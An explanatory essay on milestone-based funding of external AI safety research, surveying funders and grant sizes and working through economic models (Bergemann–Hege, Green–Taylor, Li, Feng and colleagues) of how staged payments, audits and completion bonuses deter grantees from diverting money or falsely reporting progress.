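# Milestone-based funding of external AI safety research and the diversion of grants

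## Why a funder would pay in stages

Universities, non-profits, start-ups and individuals do external AI safety research, which takes place outside the companies building frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. They study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, for instance by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave in ways its developers tried to prevent. Many of them depend on grants.

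After choosing a project, a funder has to decide when to pay. It can pay the whole sum at the start, pay in instalments as the work reaches agreed milestones, reimburse the grantee's costs, or pay only for a finished result. The timing matters because of what economists call moral hazard, which arises here because the funder rarely sees what the grantee does with the money from week to week, and the grantee may prefer to do something other than the promised work.

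Instalments seem like the natural remedy for diverted grants, since a funder that still holds half the money can refuse to send it. For this to work, the grantee has to believe both that the funder would refuse and that it would pay if the work went well.

### The money and where it comes from

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide for people considering jobs at funders. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It is also the primary funder of 80,000 Hours and supplied the $400 million figure privately.

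Coefficient Giving's published figures are a little lower. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals cover more than research, since fieldbuilding includes things like training programmes and events.

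The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory from the small grant platform Manifund, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million by adding up two public grant lists. Many of its estimates for other funders are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker with one main donor couple | $409M | $1B |
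| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organiser of grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M |

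Governments and AI companies also pay for outside research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has assembled £27 million with partners for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 grantees. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists universities, a biosecurity non-profit and a consulting company among the recipients. Some companies give no cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. A grantee can waste these credits but can't easily divert them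 to other expenses, such as rent.

More money is probably coming. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* notes in an otherwise hostile account of the company.

Individual grants vary greatly in size. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million for technical safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million for projects typically lasting six months to two years. In 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

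Few people would be available to check all this. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI-focused teams. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there quoted by 80,000 Hours, expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it has shortened its investigations and cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant. Any milestone that staff have to read, test and argue about would take up more of that time.

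### Four ways to pay

Grants are traditionally paid all at once. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes scientific grants as upfront payments "without contractible goals". Neither side can specify in advance what successful open-ended research will look like, so the funder supports a research direction and lets the researcher decide how to pursue it. Upfront payment lets the researcher hire and buy equipment immediately, but the funder loses most of its leverage as soon as it pays.

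A funder can instead split the grant into instalments, called tranches, and make the later ones depend on milestones, which are results or reports agreed in advance. 80,000 Hours lists this among a grantmaker's ordinary decisions, and says the grantmaker may guarantee additional money if the grantee hits certain milestones. A series of short grants with possible renewals can produce a similar pattern of payments, but the funder makes no promise about the next one.

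Under payment in arrears, the grantee does the work or incurs the cost first, and the funder pays afterwards. This lets the funder inspect receipts before paying, but the grantee has to cover expenses in the meantime. A university with reserves can usually do that, but an individual researcher living from one grant to the next may not be able to.

Finally, a funder can pay only for results, typically through a prize. This suits problems where everyone can recognise success. Carnehl and colleagues give the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, offered in 1908 for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997. Much safety research has no such clear endpoint, and a prize doesn't help people who cannot afford to start.

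Once a funder has paid, its only remaining remedy is a clawback, which means recovering the money from the grantee. If the funder goes bankrupt, its creditors may also try to recover the money.

### Diversion and padding

Diversion means spending grant money, or time the grant pays for, on something other than the funded project. Some forms are much more serious than others. A grantee might spend research money on a car or a holiday, or on other research, perhaps a related question that now looks more promising. A grantee might also spend the money as budgeted but do too little work. Carnehl and colleagues give other projects and conference travel as examples of what a funded researcher might prefer to the promised project.

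Only the private spending is plainly fraud. The grantee obtained the money by promising research and put it to no research use, and bank records can show as much. (An agreed salary or stipend is another matter, since its recipient may spend it on anything.)

Spending a grant on other research is much harder to condemn. If the grant has no contractible goals, the researcher may not have broken any term by changing direction, and a funder of exploratory work may want to allow that freedom. Carnehl and colleagues cite a model by Aghion and co-authors in which letting scientists choose their own questions is efficient early in a line of research, even though some will leave that line. Whether a change of direction breaches the agreement depends on what it allows and whether the grantee asked permission.

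It is difficult even to establish that a grantee did too little work, because a researcher who idled for six months and one who spent six months on a failed approach can hand in the same empty report. A grantee who lies about switching topics or working slowly is deceiving the funder, but the offence is the lie rather than the change of topic or the slow work.

A grantee pads by overstating how long the work will take, or by inventing delays or reporting real ones late, so that the funding lasts longer. 80,000 Hours points out that funders are exposed to this because much of what they know comes from applicants, who may skew it in their own favour. No study appears to have measured how common diversion or padding is among AI safety grantees, so the arguments that follow concern only the temptation to do either.

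### What holds a grantee to the work

A completion incentive is anything the grantee gains only by finishing, such as a bonus, a prize, a further grant or a reputation. The further grant probably matters a good deal to most researchers. Carnehl and colleagues describe Maurer and Scotchmer's simple model of this incentive. Holding a grant is worth v to the researcher, and doing the work takes κ in effort. In each later period, the researcher has another idea worth funding with probability λ. The researcher discounts the future at rate r. The funder supports only people who have delivered on every previous grant.

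Someone who shirks collects v once and is finished with that funder. Someone who works gets v − κ now, plus future grants worth (λ/r)(v − κ). Working pays if

λ ≥ rκ / (v − κ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grant is worth $50,000 to its holder, the effort costs $20,000 and the discount rate is 10% per period. The threat of losing future grants is then enough to keep the holder working if the chance of having another fundable idea is at least 7% per period. At a discount rate of 100%, which might describe somebody planning to take a company job next year, the required chance is 67%. The threat therefore has little effect on people who don't expect to want more grants.

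It also weakens when a researcher has other funders to turn to. The research non-profit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier*, names five principal supporters for 2025, none of which could end its work by leaving if the others stayed. But 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024, so many grantees may have no real substitute.

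Paying in tranches lets a funder threaten to withhold part of the current grant, rather than only the next one. For this to work, the grantee has to believe both that funding will end if it misses a milestone or deadline and that the next tranche will arrive if it meets the milestone.

Stopping a grant is unpleasant and often looks wasteful at the time, because the funder has already spent the first tranche, the team is in place, and a little more money might rescue the project. A grantee who foresees this has less reason to worry about the deadline. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours of several cases in which grantees had heard that they were doing badly and were still shocked when their grants were not renewed. Leniency can also be justified. Carnehl and colleagues report a result by Manso that encouraging risky projects requires tolerating early failure, so a funder that stops at the first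 missed milestone will tend to get safe proposals.

A funder can break its promise of continued funding for reasons unrelated to the research. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced three days earlier, after the recipient made public statements that the fund found objectionable. Manifund reports that an earlier grant to the same person had already been paid. The case involved no milestones, but a grantee waiting for a second payment could conclude that their own public statements might put it at risk.

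Funders may also run short of money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on his draft relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. This is weak evidence for any particular number, but the exposure itself is a reason for grantees to discount multi-year promises.

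### A two-stage illustration

How much these promises are worth is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are invented, and describe no actual grant.

A project costs $100,000 and has two stages of $50,000 each. A stage succeeds with probability 0.6 if the grantee spends that stage's money on the work, and otherwise fails. Stage 2 is possible only after stage 1 has succeeded, so if stage 1 fails, the grantee diverts any money that still arrives. A diverted dollar is worth 40 cents to the grantee, so diverting one stage's money yields a private benefit of $20,000. Let R be the grantee's private gain, in dollars, from finishing the project. How large must R be for the grantee to gain more from honest work than from diverting the money?

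If the funder pays the whole grant on the first day, a grantee who starts honestly finishes both stages with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Stage 1 fails with probability 0.4, and the grantee then diverts the remaining $50,000. That money is worth $20,000 to the grantee, so it adds 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000 on average. A grantee who diverts everything at the start gets $40,000. If R is the grantee's reward for finishing, starting honestly is at least as good when 0.36R + 8,000 ≥ 40,000, which requires R to be at least about $88,900.

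Suppose the funder splits the grant into two tranches, can verify the milestone, and keeps both promises. Diverting tranche 1 yields the grantee $20,000 and ends the grant. Honest work yields 0.36R, with nothing left over after a failure. Honest work therefore pays at least as well as diversion if 0.36R ≥ $20,000, which requires R to be at least about $55,600. Staging also saves money when everyone is honest, because the funder expects to pay $80,000 instead of $100,000.

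Suppose next that the funder pays tranche 2 half the time when the grantee misses the milestone. The diverter now expects $30,000. The honest grantee gains too, by $4,000 on average, and the threshold rises to about $72,200. If the funder instead never pays after a miss but withholds tranche 2 in 30% of the cases where the grantee met the milestone, the chance of finishing falls from 0.36 to 0.252, and R must reach about $79,400.

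If the funder cannot verify the milestone at all, a grantee who did nothing in stage 1 will report success and still receive tranche 2, so the threshold returns to $88,900.

| Arrangement | Honest work pays if | Smallest R |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grant at once | 0.36R + 8,000 ≥ 40,000 | $88,900 |
| Two tranches, funder keeps both promises | 0.36R ≥ 20,000 | $55,600 |
| Funder pays half the time after a miss | 0.36R + 4,000 ≥ 30,000 | $72,200 |
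| Funder withholds 30% of the time after a success | 0.252R ≥ 20,000 | $79,400 |
| Both of these faults together | 0.252R + 4,000 ≥ 30,000 | $103,200 |
| Funder cannot verify the milestone | 0.36R + 8,000 ≥ 40,000 | $88,900 |

The combined case comes out worse than paying everything on the first day. A funder that always pays after a miss only loses the benefit of staging and ends up at $88,900. But a funder that too often fails to pay after a success can make staging harmful. In this example, that happens once the funder withholds more than 37.5% of earned second tranches, even if it never pays for a miss. A hurried reviewer who fails 30% of good work has the same effect on the grantee's incentives as a funder that breaks its promise to pay for good work 30% of the time.

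The thresholds also depend on how much diversion is worth to the researcher, and 40 cents may be low for someone who would divert the money to a favourite project. At 80 cents, every figure in the table doubles, but the ranking stays the same.

Where R is too small, the funder can add to it with a completion bonus. A grantee with an R of $60,000 would work honestly if paid in tranches with both promises kept, but would divert a grant that arrived all at once. A bonus of about $28,900 would be enough to make that grantee work honestly even with a single upfront grant. Since the project succeeds only 36% of the time, the bonus would cost the funder $10,400 on average, provided the funder can tell when a project is finished.

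Paying only for the result leaves no grant money to divert, but moves the whole cost to the researcher. A researcher who paid for the same project themselves would spend $50,000 on stage 1 and, with probability 0.6, another $50,000 on stage 2. They would spend $80,000 on average for a 36% chance of success, so the prize and R together would have to reach about $222,200, even if the researcher could borrow without interest and did not mind the risk. A prize equal to the project's $100,000 budget would attract only people with an R above $122,200.

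## The Bergemann–Hege model: a funder who cannot commit to a stopping date

The two-stage example took the funder's reliability as given. In practice, whether a funder stops depends partly on what it could gain from one more payment. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, modelled this decision for a project that may be impossible, where only further spending can show whether it works. They mostly discuss start-ups and drug development, but they say that governments, universities and research foundations face the same problem.

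The funder in Bergemann and Hege's model cannot commit to stopping. It pays whenever the next payment looks worthwhile, whatever it said earlier. In the 2001 version, Bergemann and Hege find that funding then ends too soon, and that the project does better if the funder can't see how the researcher spends the money. The abstract of the journal version, *The Financing of Innovation* (2005), repeats the first finding but describes the choice between watching and not watching only as a trade-off.

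### A project that may be impossible

A researcher has an idea but no money. The idea is either good or bad, and both sides initially believe it is good with probability α. In each period the funder can supply cλ dollars. If the idea is good and the researcher spends the money on it, the project succeeds in that period with probability λ. A bad idea never succeeds. Success is worth R, the whole value of the finished project rather than the grantee's private gain. Since a good idea takes 1/λ periods on average, c is the expected cost of completing one.

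Every period of honest work without success makes the idea look worse. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

α′ = α(1 − λ) / (1 − λα).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the idea starts with a 75% chance of being good, that a period costs $20,000, and that a good idea succeeds in 20% of periods. Then c is $100,000. Let R be $500,000. The probability that the idea is good drops to 70.6% after one failed period, 38.6% after seven, and 17.1% after twelve.

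If the researcher were certain to do the work, the funder should continue as long as the expected return covers the cost (αλR ≥ cλ), which means until α falls below c/R. Here c/R is 20%, so the funder would make up to twelve payments.

### What it costs to keep the researcher honest

The researcher can keep the money instead of spending it on research, and a diverted dollar is worth a full dollar to them. To discourage this, the contract gives the researcher a share s of the value of a success. It pays nothing for failure, because a researcher who had diverted the money could also claim a payment for failure.

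On the last payment, the researcher works only if αλsR ≥ cλ. The funder's share must cover its costs, so αλ(1 − s)R ≥ cλ. Adding the two conditions gives α ≥ 2c/R. The project's expected return must be at least twice the payment, enough to repay the funder and to give the researcher as much as diverting the money would. Funding therefore ends at a probability of 40% in the example, after at most seven payments, and the overall chance of success falls from 70% to 59%. If a diverted dollar were worth only 40 cents to the researcher, as in the two-stage example, funding would stop at 28%.

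Earlier payments are harder to protect, because a researcher who succeeds also loses the funding that would have followed. Let V(α) be what the researcher expects to gain from the future when the idea has probability α of being good, and let δ be the weight the researcher puts on the next period. If the funder can see what happens to the money, the researcher works when

αλsR + δ(1 − αλ)V(α′) ≥ cλ + δV(α).

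The left side is the expected reward for success plus the value of continuing after an honest failure, which makes the idea look worse. The right side is the diverted money plus the value of continuing with an idea that looks as good as before. So the reward has to compensate the researcher for today's $20,000 and the prospect of more money later.

That prospect can be worth more than the project. At a discount rate r of 10% per period, $20,000 every period forever is worth $200,000 today (cλ/r), while the project is worth only about $160,000 even if the researcher is perfectly honest. No share of the proceeds could persuade someone to give up an endless grant of that size, so the funder can't offer one.

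### When the funder sees where the money goes

Bergemann and Hege call the first arrangement relationship financing. The funder knows when the researcher has diverted a payment, but cannot prove it to a court.

The researcher can return with the same proposal, and a funder who cannot commit to a stopping date will accept it. Nobody has tested the idea since the last payment, so its prospects are as good as they were then. If that payment was worth making, the next one is too.

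The two sides could try to agree on a punishment in advance. Bergemann and Hege consider a project that is certain to succeed eventually, with a funder who pays at full speed but slows down permanently after any diversion. This would deter the researcher from diverting funds if both sides expected the slowdown to happen. After a diversion, though, returning to full speed would benefit the researcher and leave the funder no worse off, so they would renegotiate.

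The funder can release the money more slowly from the start, which makes the prospect of future funding less valuable. Under Bergemann and Hege's formulas, the funder in the example pays at about 50% of the full rate when the idea has a 75% chance of being good, at 30% when the chance is 67%, and at 5% when it is 50%. The rate approaches zero as the chance approaches 40%. At these rates, the chance would take more than 30 periods without success to fall from 75% to 50%, compared with five or six at the full rate. I doubt any foundation pays grants this way, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

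### When the funder sees only the results

Under arm's-length financing, the funder sees whether the project has succeeded but not what the researcher did with the money. The funder expects the researcher to work honestly and treats each period without success as evidence against the idea.

A researcher who diverts the first payment knows that the chance that the project can succeed is still 75%, while the funder now puts it at 70.6%. After seven unsuccessful payments, the funder believes the project is no longer worth supporting and stops. A researcher who diverted all seven would get only $140,000 before discounting and could not start again.

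The researcher's condition becomes

αλsR + δ(1 − αλ)V(α′) ≥ cλ + δ(α/α′)V(α′).

The factor α/α′ reflects the researcher's private knowledge. A diverter knows that the idea is better than the funder thinks, so any future reward for success is more likely to pay off. This raises the value of continuing by about 6% in the first period. Because the funder does not monitor the researcher, the contract has to compensate for this gain as well.

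Bergemann and Hege prove that, with no outside limit on how long the project can run, the benefit of a finite horizon always outweighs this cost. At every level of belief, the funder releases money at least as fast as it would if it could see the diversion. In the example, the funder pays at the full rate until it stops, and the researcher expects to gain about $153,000, compared with $100,000 if the funder could see the diversion. The stopping point is still 40%, so the project ends too early either way.

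The 2001 paper calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. Only the researcher gains, because funders compete for projects in the model and the funder just breaks even under either arrangement. Bergemann and Hege also consider a funder who sets the terms. If the project is valuable enough and spending is unobserved, that funder could keep some of the surplus, and the project would also be delayed less.

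### Why closer monitoring can backfire

A funder who discovers a diversion also learns that the idea has not failed. This gives the funder a reason to continue that a less informed funder wouldn't have, so better information about spending makes it harder to threaten to stop.

The argument holds only if the funder doesn't find out how the money was used. If the funder could check the accounts after seven bad periods, a researcher who had diverted the money might welcome the inspection, since it would show that the project still deserved support. Bergemann and Hege don't explain what prevents the funder from checking, although they suggest that it may lack the staff or expertise. Coefficient's shortage of staff might prevent it from checking small grants, but nobody appears to have tested this.

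The result also depends on the funder having no other way to commit to a stopping date. Bergemann and Hege note that the ranking reverses if the project has a short enough fixed deadline. For example, a fund that must close on a given date already has a believable stopping point, so it gives up less by monitoring. A funder that can prove private spending may also be able to recover the money, which the model rules out. The case against monitoring is strongest when researchers work slowly or quietly change topic, which a funder might notice but could rarely prove.

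*Incentives for experimenting agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) supports the concern about future funding. It finds that the more a researcher can expect to receive after a failure, the more it costs to motivate work now. In its most efficient arrangements, the researcher does as much as possible early on, then the relationship switches to the worst continuation available. A funder who can commit fully may do much better. *Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu) adds hidden differences in researchers' ability, and finds that learning, hidden ability and hidden effort prevent an efficient outcome only in combination.

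### Audits that reveal who the grantee is

A funder's threat to stop after a diversion is more credible when the diversion gives the funder new information about the grantee. Everyone in Bergemann and Hege's model knows from the start that the researcher will divert funds whenever doing so is worthwhile, so catching a diversion gives the funder no new information. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, instead assume that some agencies always carry out their projects, that others act strategically, and that the funder does not know which kind it is dealing with.

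In each period the funder can refuse to pay, pay without an audit, or pay under an audit programme that inspects the project with some probability. The agency knows the funder's choice before deciding whether to do the work. The funder makes no commitment about future periods, but it stops paying an agency caught diverting, because the diversion shows that the agency is strategic and the funder expects it to divert again.

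The funder puts every project by an agency with a middling reputation under the audit programme. A strategic agency with such a reputation sometimes does the work and sometimes diverts the advance. If the first inspection finds that it did the work, its reputation rises to a threshold at which the funder begins to pay for some projects without auditing them. From then on, the strategic agency completes every project under the audit programme and diverts the advance for every project outside it. It can collect clean reports indefinitely, and the funder learns nothing from them about the unaudited projects.

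Cheaper audits have an odd effect. Suppose a project costs the funder $100,000 and produces $200,000 of public benefit, and the programme inspects half of the projects it covers. Suppose also that payoffs in the next period count for 90% as much as payoffs in the present one, and that half of all agencies are committed to the work. These numbers are invented, but the formulas are Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's.

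| Outcome | Audit programme costs $20,000 | Audit programme costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation at which audits relax | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that a strategic agency does the first inspected project | 11% | 5% |
| Chance that an agency keeps its funding | 56% | 53% |
| Long-run share of periods with a completed project | 54% | 52% |
| Funder's expected net benefit per agency | $347,000 | $379,000 |

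Cheaper audits benefit the funder, but fewer projects reach completion. When auditing costs less, the funder waits for stronger evidence before relaxing, and more of the strategic agencies fail the first inspection, which loses some useful work they would have done later. Better detection at the same cost increases the amount of completed work and leaves the chance of continued funding unchanged.

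So monitoring can help even when the funder has made no binding promise to stop. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov cite a field study by Olken in which announcing a higher chance of audits reduced missing expenditure on village road projects. Their model assumes that inspections are never wrong, which is more plausible for a road than for a failed experiment. They show that false accusations would break the equilibrium, because an honest grantee and a dishonest one could then receive the same bad report.

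### Promises to pay that nobody can check

Some funders would find it costly to break a commitment to continue, but a grantee may not know which ones.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a person who offers a contract and decides whether to honour it after the other side has acted. Only that person knows how tempting it will be to break the contract. Li finds that even the most reliable person ends up contracting as if everyone knew them to be the least reliable.

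In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor then decides how much to lend. If the borrower doesn't repay, a court hands its assets to the investor. Suppose a weak borrower has assets of 0.1, a strong one has more than 0.3, and the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the borrower is strong. Both types could offer 50% interest and receive a loan of 0.2. The strong borrower would repay 0.3, while the weak one would default and hand over 0.1.

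The strong borrower could then offer slightly less than 20% interest. An investor who was sure of repayment would lend almost as much as before, so the strong borrower would gain from the lower rate. The weak borrower never pays the interest and would lose a little from the smaller loan. The investor should therefore conclude that only the strong borrower would make this offer, which rules out the original arrangement. The lower offer can't last either, because the weak borrower would imitate it if it became the strong borrower's usual offer. In the only stable outcome, both offer the roughly 9% that the weak borrower could credibly pay.

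Li extends the result to government procurement, which is closer to a milestone grant. A supplier delivers a service, and the agency either pays or accepts a penalty for refusing. Again, every agency gets the same terms as the one facing the mildest penalty, as long as the supplier doesn't randomise its response. By analogy, a foundation with ample reserves and a strict board would get no extra effort from grantees who couldn't tell it apart from a careless one.

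According to Li, only measures that improve the worst case help. Placing the second tranche with an independent third party before work begins would probably qualify, because the grantee would no longer have to guess how reliable the funder is. Li models a one-time contract and acknowledges that earlier models of repeated relationships led to the opposite conclusion. The result seems more relevant to a new funder than to one whose grantees can ask previous recipients whether it paid.

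### Where the assumptions fit safety research badly

In Bergemann and Hege's model, the project ends in a single success that everyone recognises. Much safety research has no such endpoint, and showing that a method fails can itself be useful. The funder would then have no obvious event to reward, and a period without a breakthrough wouldn't necessarily count against the idea. Klein (2016) partly relaxes the assumption of a recognisable success by studying a funder who cannot tell a true success from a faked one, and shows that a contract can still produce an honest investigation. But his researcher is still testing one hypothesis that is either true or false.

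The rewards are also unrealistic for a charity. A start-up's founder can keep shares in the company, but a safety result usually produces no revenue to divide. A philanthropic funder could offer a cash bonus instead, but the model's contract would give the researcher about $367,000 for a success in the first period of the example, more than eighteen times that period's grant.

Such a bonus has to be large because the model's researcher values only money. Someone who cares about preventing harm from AI has another reason to finish, so a smaller bonus might be enough. But caring about harm would not necessarily make them willing to stop. Bergemann and Hege point out that researchers may withhold bad news because they are overconfident, and a person devoted to a particular approach might sincerely want funding long after the evidence suggested it would not work.

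Diversion in the model is also pure loss, which isn't true when a grantee moves to a related safety question. A funder who could observe such a move might have a better reason to continue than the funder in the model has, and stopping the grant might be a mistake.

I think the model's most doubtful assumption for a large safety funder is that the funder deals with only one researcher. A funder with hundreds of grantees might refuse to rescue a promising project so that the others keep believing its threats to stop funding. This only works if the other grantees hear about the refusal and understand the reason for it, which is far from guaranteed when grant decisions are private.

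In Bergemann and Hege's model, the researcher has nothing to report between the first payment and success, whereas a real grantee usually knows whether the first half of the work is finished and can lie about it.

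## Self-reported progress, false delays and completion bonuses: the Green–Taylor model and its successors

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the grantee sees the first. The second completes the project, so everyone can see it. The grantee can divert the money while the project runs.

In Green and Taylor's model, unlike Bergemann and Hege's, both sides know that the project can succeed, and the funder keeps every promise, including a promise to stop funding. The remaining problems are diversion and false reports. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had encountered false reports, mostly about estimates and project status. The figure includes anyone who had ever encountered one, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false.

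### A bonus that falls over time

Green and Taylor start with a project that needs only one breakthrough. The funder spends c per month. If the grantee works, the breakthrough arrives at a rate of λ per month, so it takes 1/λ months on average. A grantee who diverts the money makes no progress and gains φ per month. The finished project is worth Π to the funder, and neither side discounts the future.

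Suppose the project costs $10,000 a month, diverting that money is worth $4,000 a month to the grantee (40 cents on the dollar, as before), a breakthrough takes ten months on average, and the finished project is worth $300,000. These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.

A grantee who has not finished by the deadline has almost no funding left to lose, so the bonus R only has to outweigh the gain from diverting funds at that moment. Working earns the bonus at rate λ and diverting earns φ, so R must satisfy λR ≥ φ, which requires a bonus of at least φ/λ, or $40,000.

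A month earlier, finishing has a cost for the grantee, because it ends the funding and with it the chance to divert another $4,000. The bonus must cover this too, which brings it to $44,000. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so that

R = φ/λ + φ × (months left).

The bonus therefore falls by $4,000 a month. Under this schedule, a grantee who has not finished expects to gain $4,000 for each month left before the deadline, whether they work or divert the grant, so diversion offers no advantage.

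A constant bonus would also work, but it would have to be much larger, because a grantee who can collect the same amount later loses almost nothing by diverting funds for a while. With a deadline of 16 months, a constant bonus would have to be about $200,000 to keep the grantee working from the start, while the falling bonus begins at about $104,000.

The funder chooses the deadline by weighing the chance of success against the bonus. Each additional month adds $4,000 to what the grantee expects to receive and adds less and less to the chance of finishing. The best deadline is

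T = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − c)/φ],

which is 16 months in the example. The project then succeeds 80% of the time, and the grantee expects about $64,000. A funder who could watch the work would never stop this project, since the idea is known to be good. The deadline exists only to limit what the funder must pay to prevent diversion.

### When only the grantee sees the first breakthrough

Now let the project need two breakthroughs, each taking ten months on average, and let the finished project be worth $600,000.

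A single deadline no longer prevents diversion. A grantee with two months left and no breakthrough has a 1.8% chance of achieving both breakthroughs in time. Diverting funds for those two months is worth $8,000, so the grantee would prefer to work only if the bonus exceeded about $457,000. The required bonus grows without limit as the deadline approaches. Green and Taylor prove that under any single deadline with a bounded bonus, a grantee without the first breakthrough eventually gives up and diverts the remaining funds.

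A funder who could check the first breakthrough would end the project at that point. If the funder can't check it, threatening to end the project only produces false reports, as in the earlier two-stage example.

The funder could instead pay $8,000 to a grantee who admits, two months before the end, that there has been no breakthrough. That is exactly how much the grantee could have diverted, so the grantee has no reason to lie, and the funder saves the other $12,000 it would have spent. But this ends a project that might still have succeeded.

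In Green and Taylor's optimal contract, the funder gambles on the project instead. For the example, their formulas give the following terms.

| Situation | What the funder does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the soft deadline | Pays without asking for reports, and offers a completion bonus that falls over time | 22 months, with a bonus falling from $228,000 to $139,000 |
| The grantee reports the first breakthrough at the soft deadline | Sets a hard deadline for finishing | About 15 more months |
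| The grantee reports no breakthrough | Begins a probation with random cancellation | Cancellation at a rate of 6.8% a month |
| The grantee reports the breakthrough during probation | Ends the probation and sets the hard deadline | About 15 months from the report |

A grantee who reaches month 22 without the first breakthrough could falsely report one and receive 15 more months of money to divert, worth about $59,000, after which the project would end. An honest report leads to probation. The funder might cancel at any time, but a grantee who achieves the breakthrough before cancellation still receives the full 15 months to finish. Green and Taylor set the cancellation rate so that probation is worth the same amount to the grantee as lying, so the grantee loses nothing by telling the truth, and keeps working.

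A grantee who already has the first breakthrough is better off reporting it. They have a 77% chance of finishing within 15 months, and would risk cancellation by staying silent.

The funder cannot offer more than 15 months after a report without making false reports more attractive. It also has to stop the clock during probation. If the clock kept running, a grantee who achieved the first breakthrough late would have too little time for the second, and the work would no longer be worth doing.

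Unverified reports can therefore help, as long as reporting success also commits the grantee to a short final deadline. A grant on these terms would resemble a first tranche of about $223,000 and a second of up to $147,000, with the grantee returning any unspent money on completion. About 11% of honest grantees would still lack the first breakthrough at the soft deadline, and about 59% of those would achieve it before cancellation. Overall, 89% of projects would finish.

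A funder is unlikely to announce a monthly lottery over cancellation, but Green and Taylor note that it could draw a cancellation date once and keep it secret. They also liken random cancellation to the vague penalties of public funders. The US National Institutes of Health warns that a grantee may lose some funding if a report is extremely late, and the National Science Foundation reserves the right to withhold payments. The resemblance is loose, because a grantee facing a vague penalty may assume that the funder will always be lenient, whereas the contract works only if the grantee knows roughly how likely cancellation is.

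Green and Taylor draw three further conclusions about how to design a project:

- A small reporting burden can help the funder. Every grantee who intends to lie at the soft deadline must bear it, while an honest grantee who finishes earlier avoids it. A heavy burden does more harm than good.
- The first stage should be somewhat harder than the second, since the contract allows more time for it. Making it much harder removes the benefit.
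- The grantee should be able to tell whether the first stage is complete. A grantee who doesn't know is easier to motivate near the deadline, but the funder then cannot avoid cancelling projects that are halfway done.

That last piece of information may be worth little. In the example, the funder expects a net gain of about $200,000 from the contract with reports and about $197,000 if neither side can see the first breakthrough.

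### False setbacks and late reports

A grantee can also explain slow work by claiming that something went wrong. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) models this form of padding. The project is complete once the grantee has worked for a fixed period without a setback. Setbacks occur at random while the grantee works, each one destroys all progress so far, and only the grantee sees them.

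A grantee can hide diversion in two ways. It can divert the money for three months and then report a setback that never happened, or it can suffer a real setback, divert the money for three months and only then report it. Feng and colleagues find that a contract that does just enough to remove the gain from late reports also removes the gain from false ones.

The contract gives the grantee a time budget that counts down monthly. A grantee who delivers receives a fixed fee plus a payment for each month left in the budget. If the grantee reports a setback while enough time remains to start again and finish, the funder does nothing. If too little time remains, the funder chooses at random between cancelling the project and restoring the budget to the minimum time needed. The probability of an extension is the time left divided by that minimum.

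Suppose a project needs six months without interruption, setbacks occur once every ten months on average, and the costs are as before. If the finished project is worth $140,000, the best initial budget is exactly six months, and the fixed fee is about $33,000.

A grantee who suffers a setback after two months has four months left. Reporting it immediately gives a 4/6 chance of a fresh six-month budget. That budget is worth $24,000 to the grantee, so the report is worth $16,000. Waiting a month lets the grantee divert $4,000, but lowers the chance to 3/6 and the value of the report to $12,000. The total is still $16,000, so the grantee gains nothing by waiting.

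A grantee also gains nothing by falsely claiming a setback. One who diverts the first three months of funding and then invents a setback has gained $12,000 and has an even chance of an extension worth $24,000. The expected total is $24,000, the same as an honest grantee could expect from the start.

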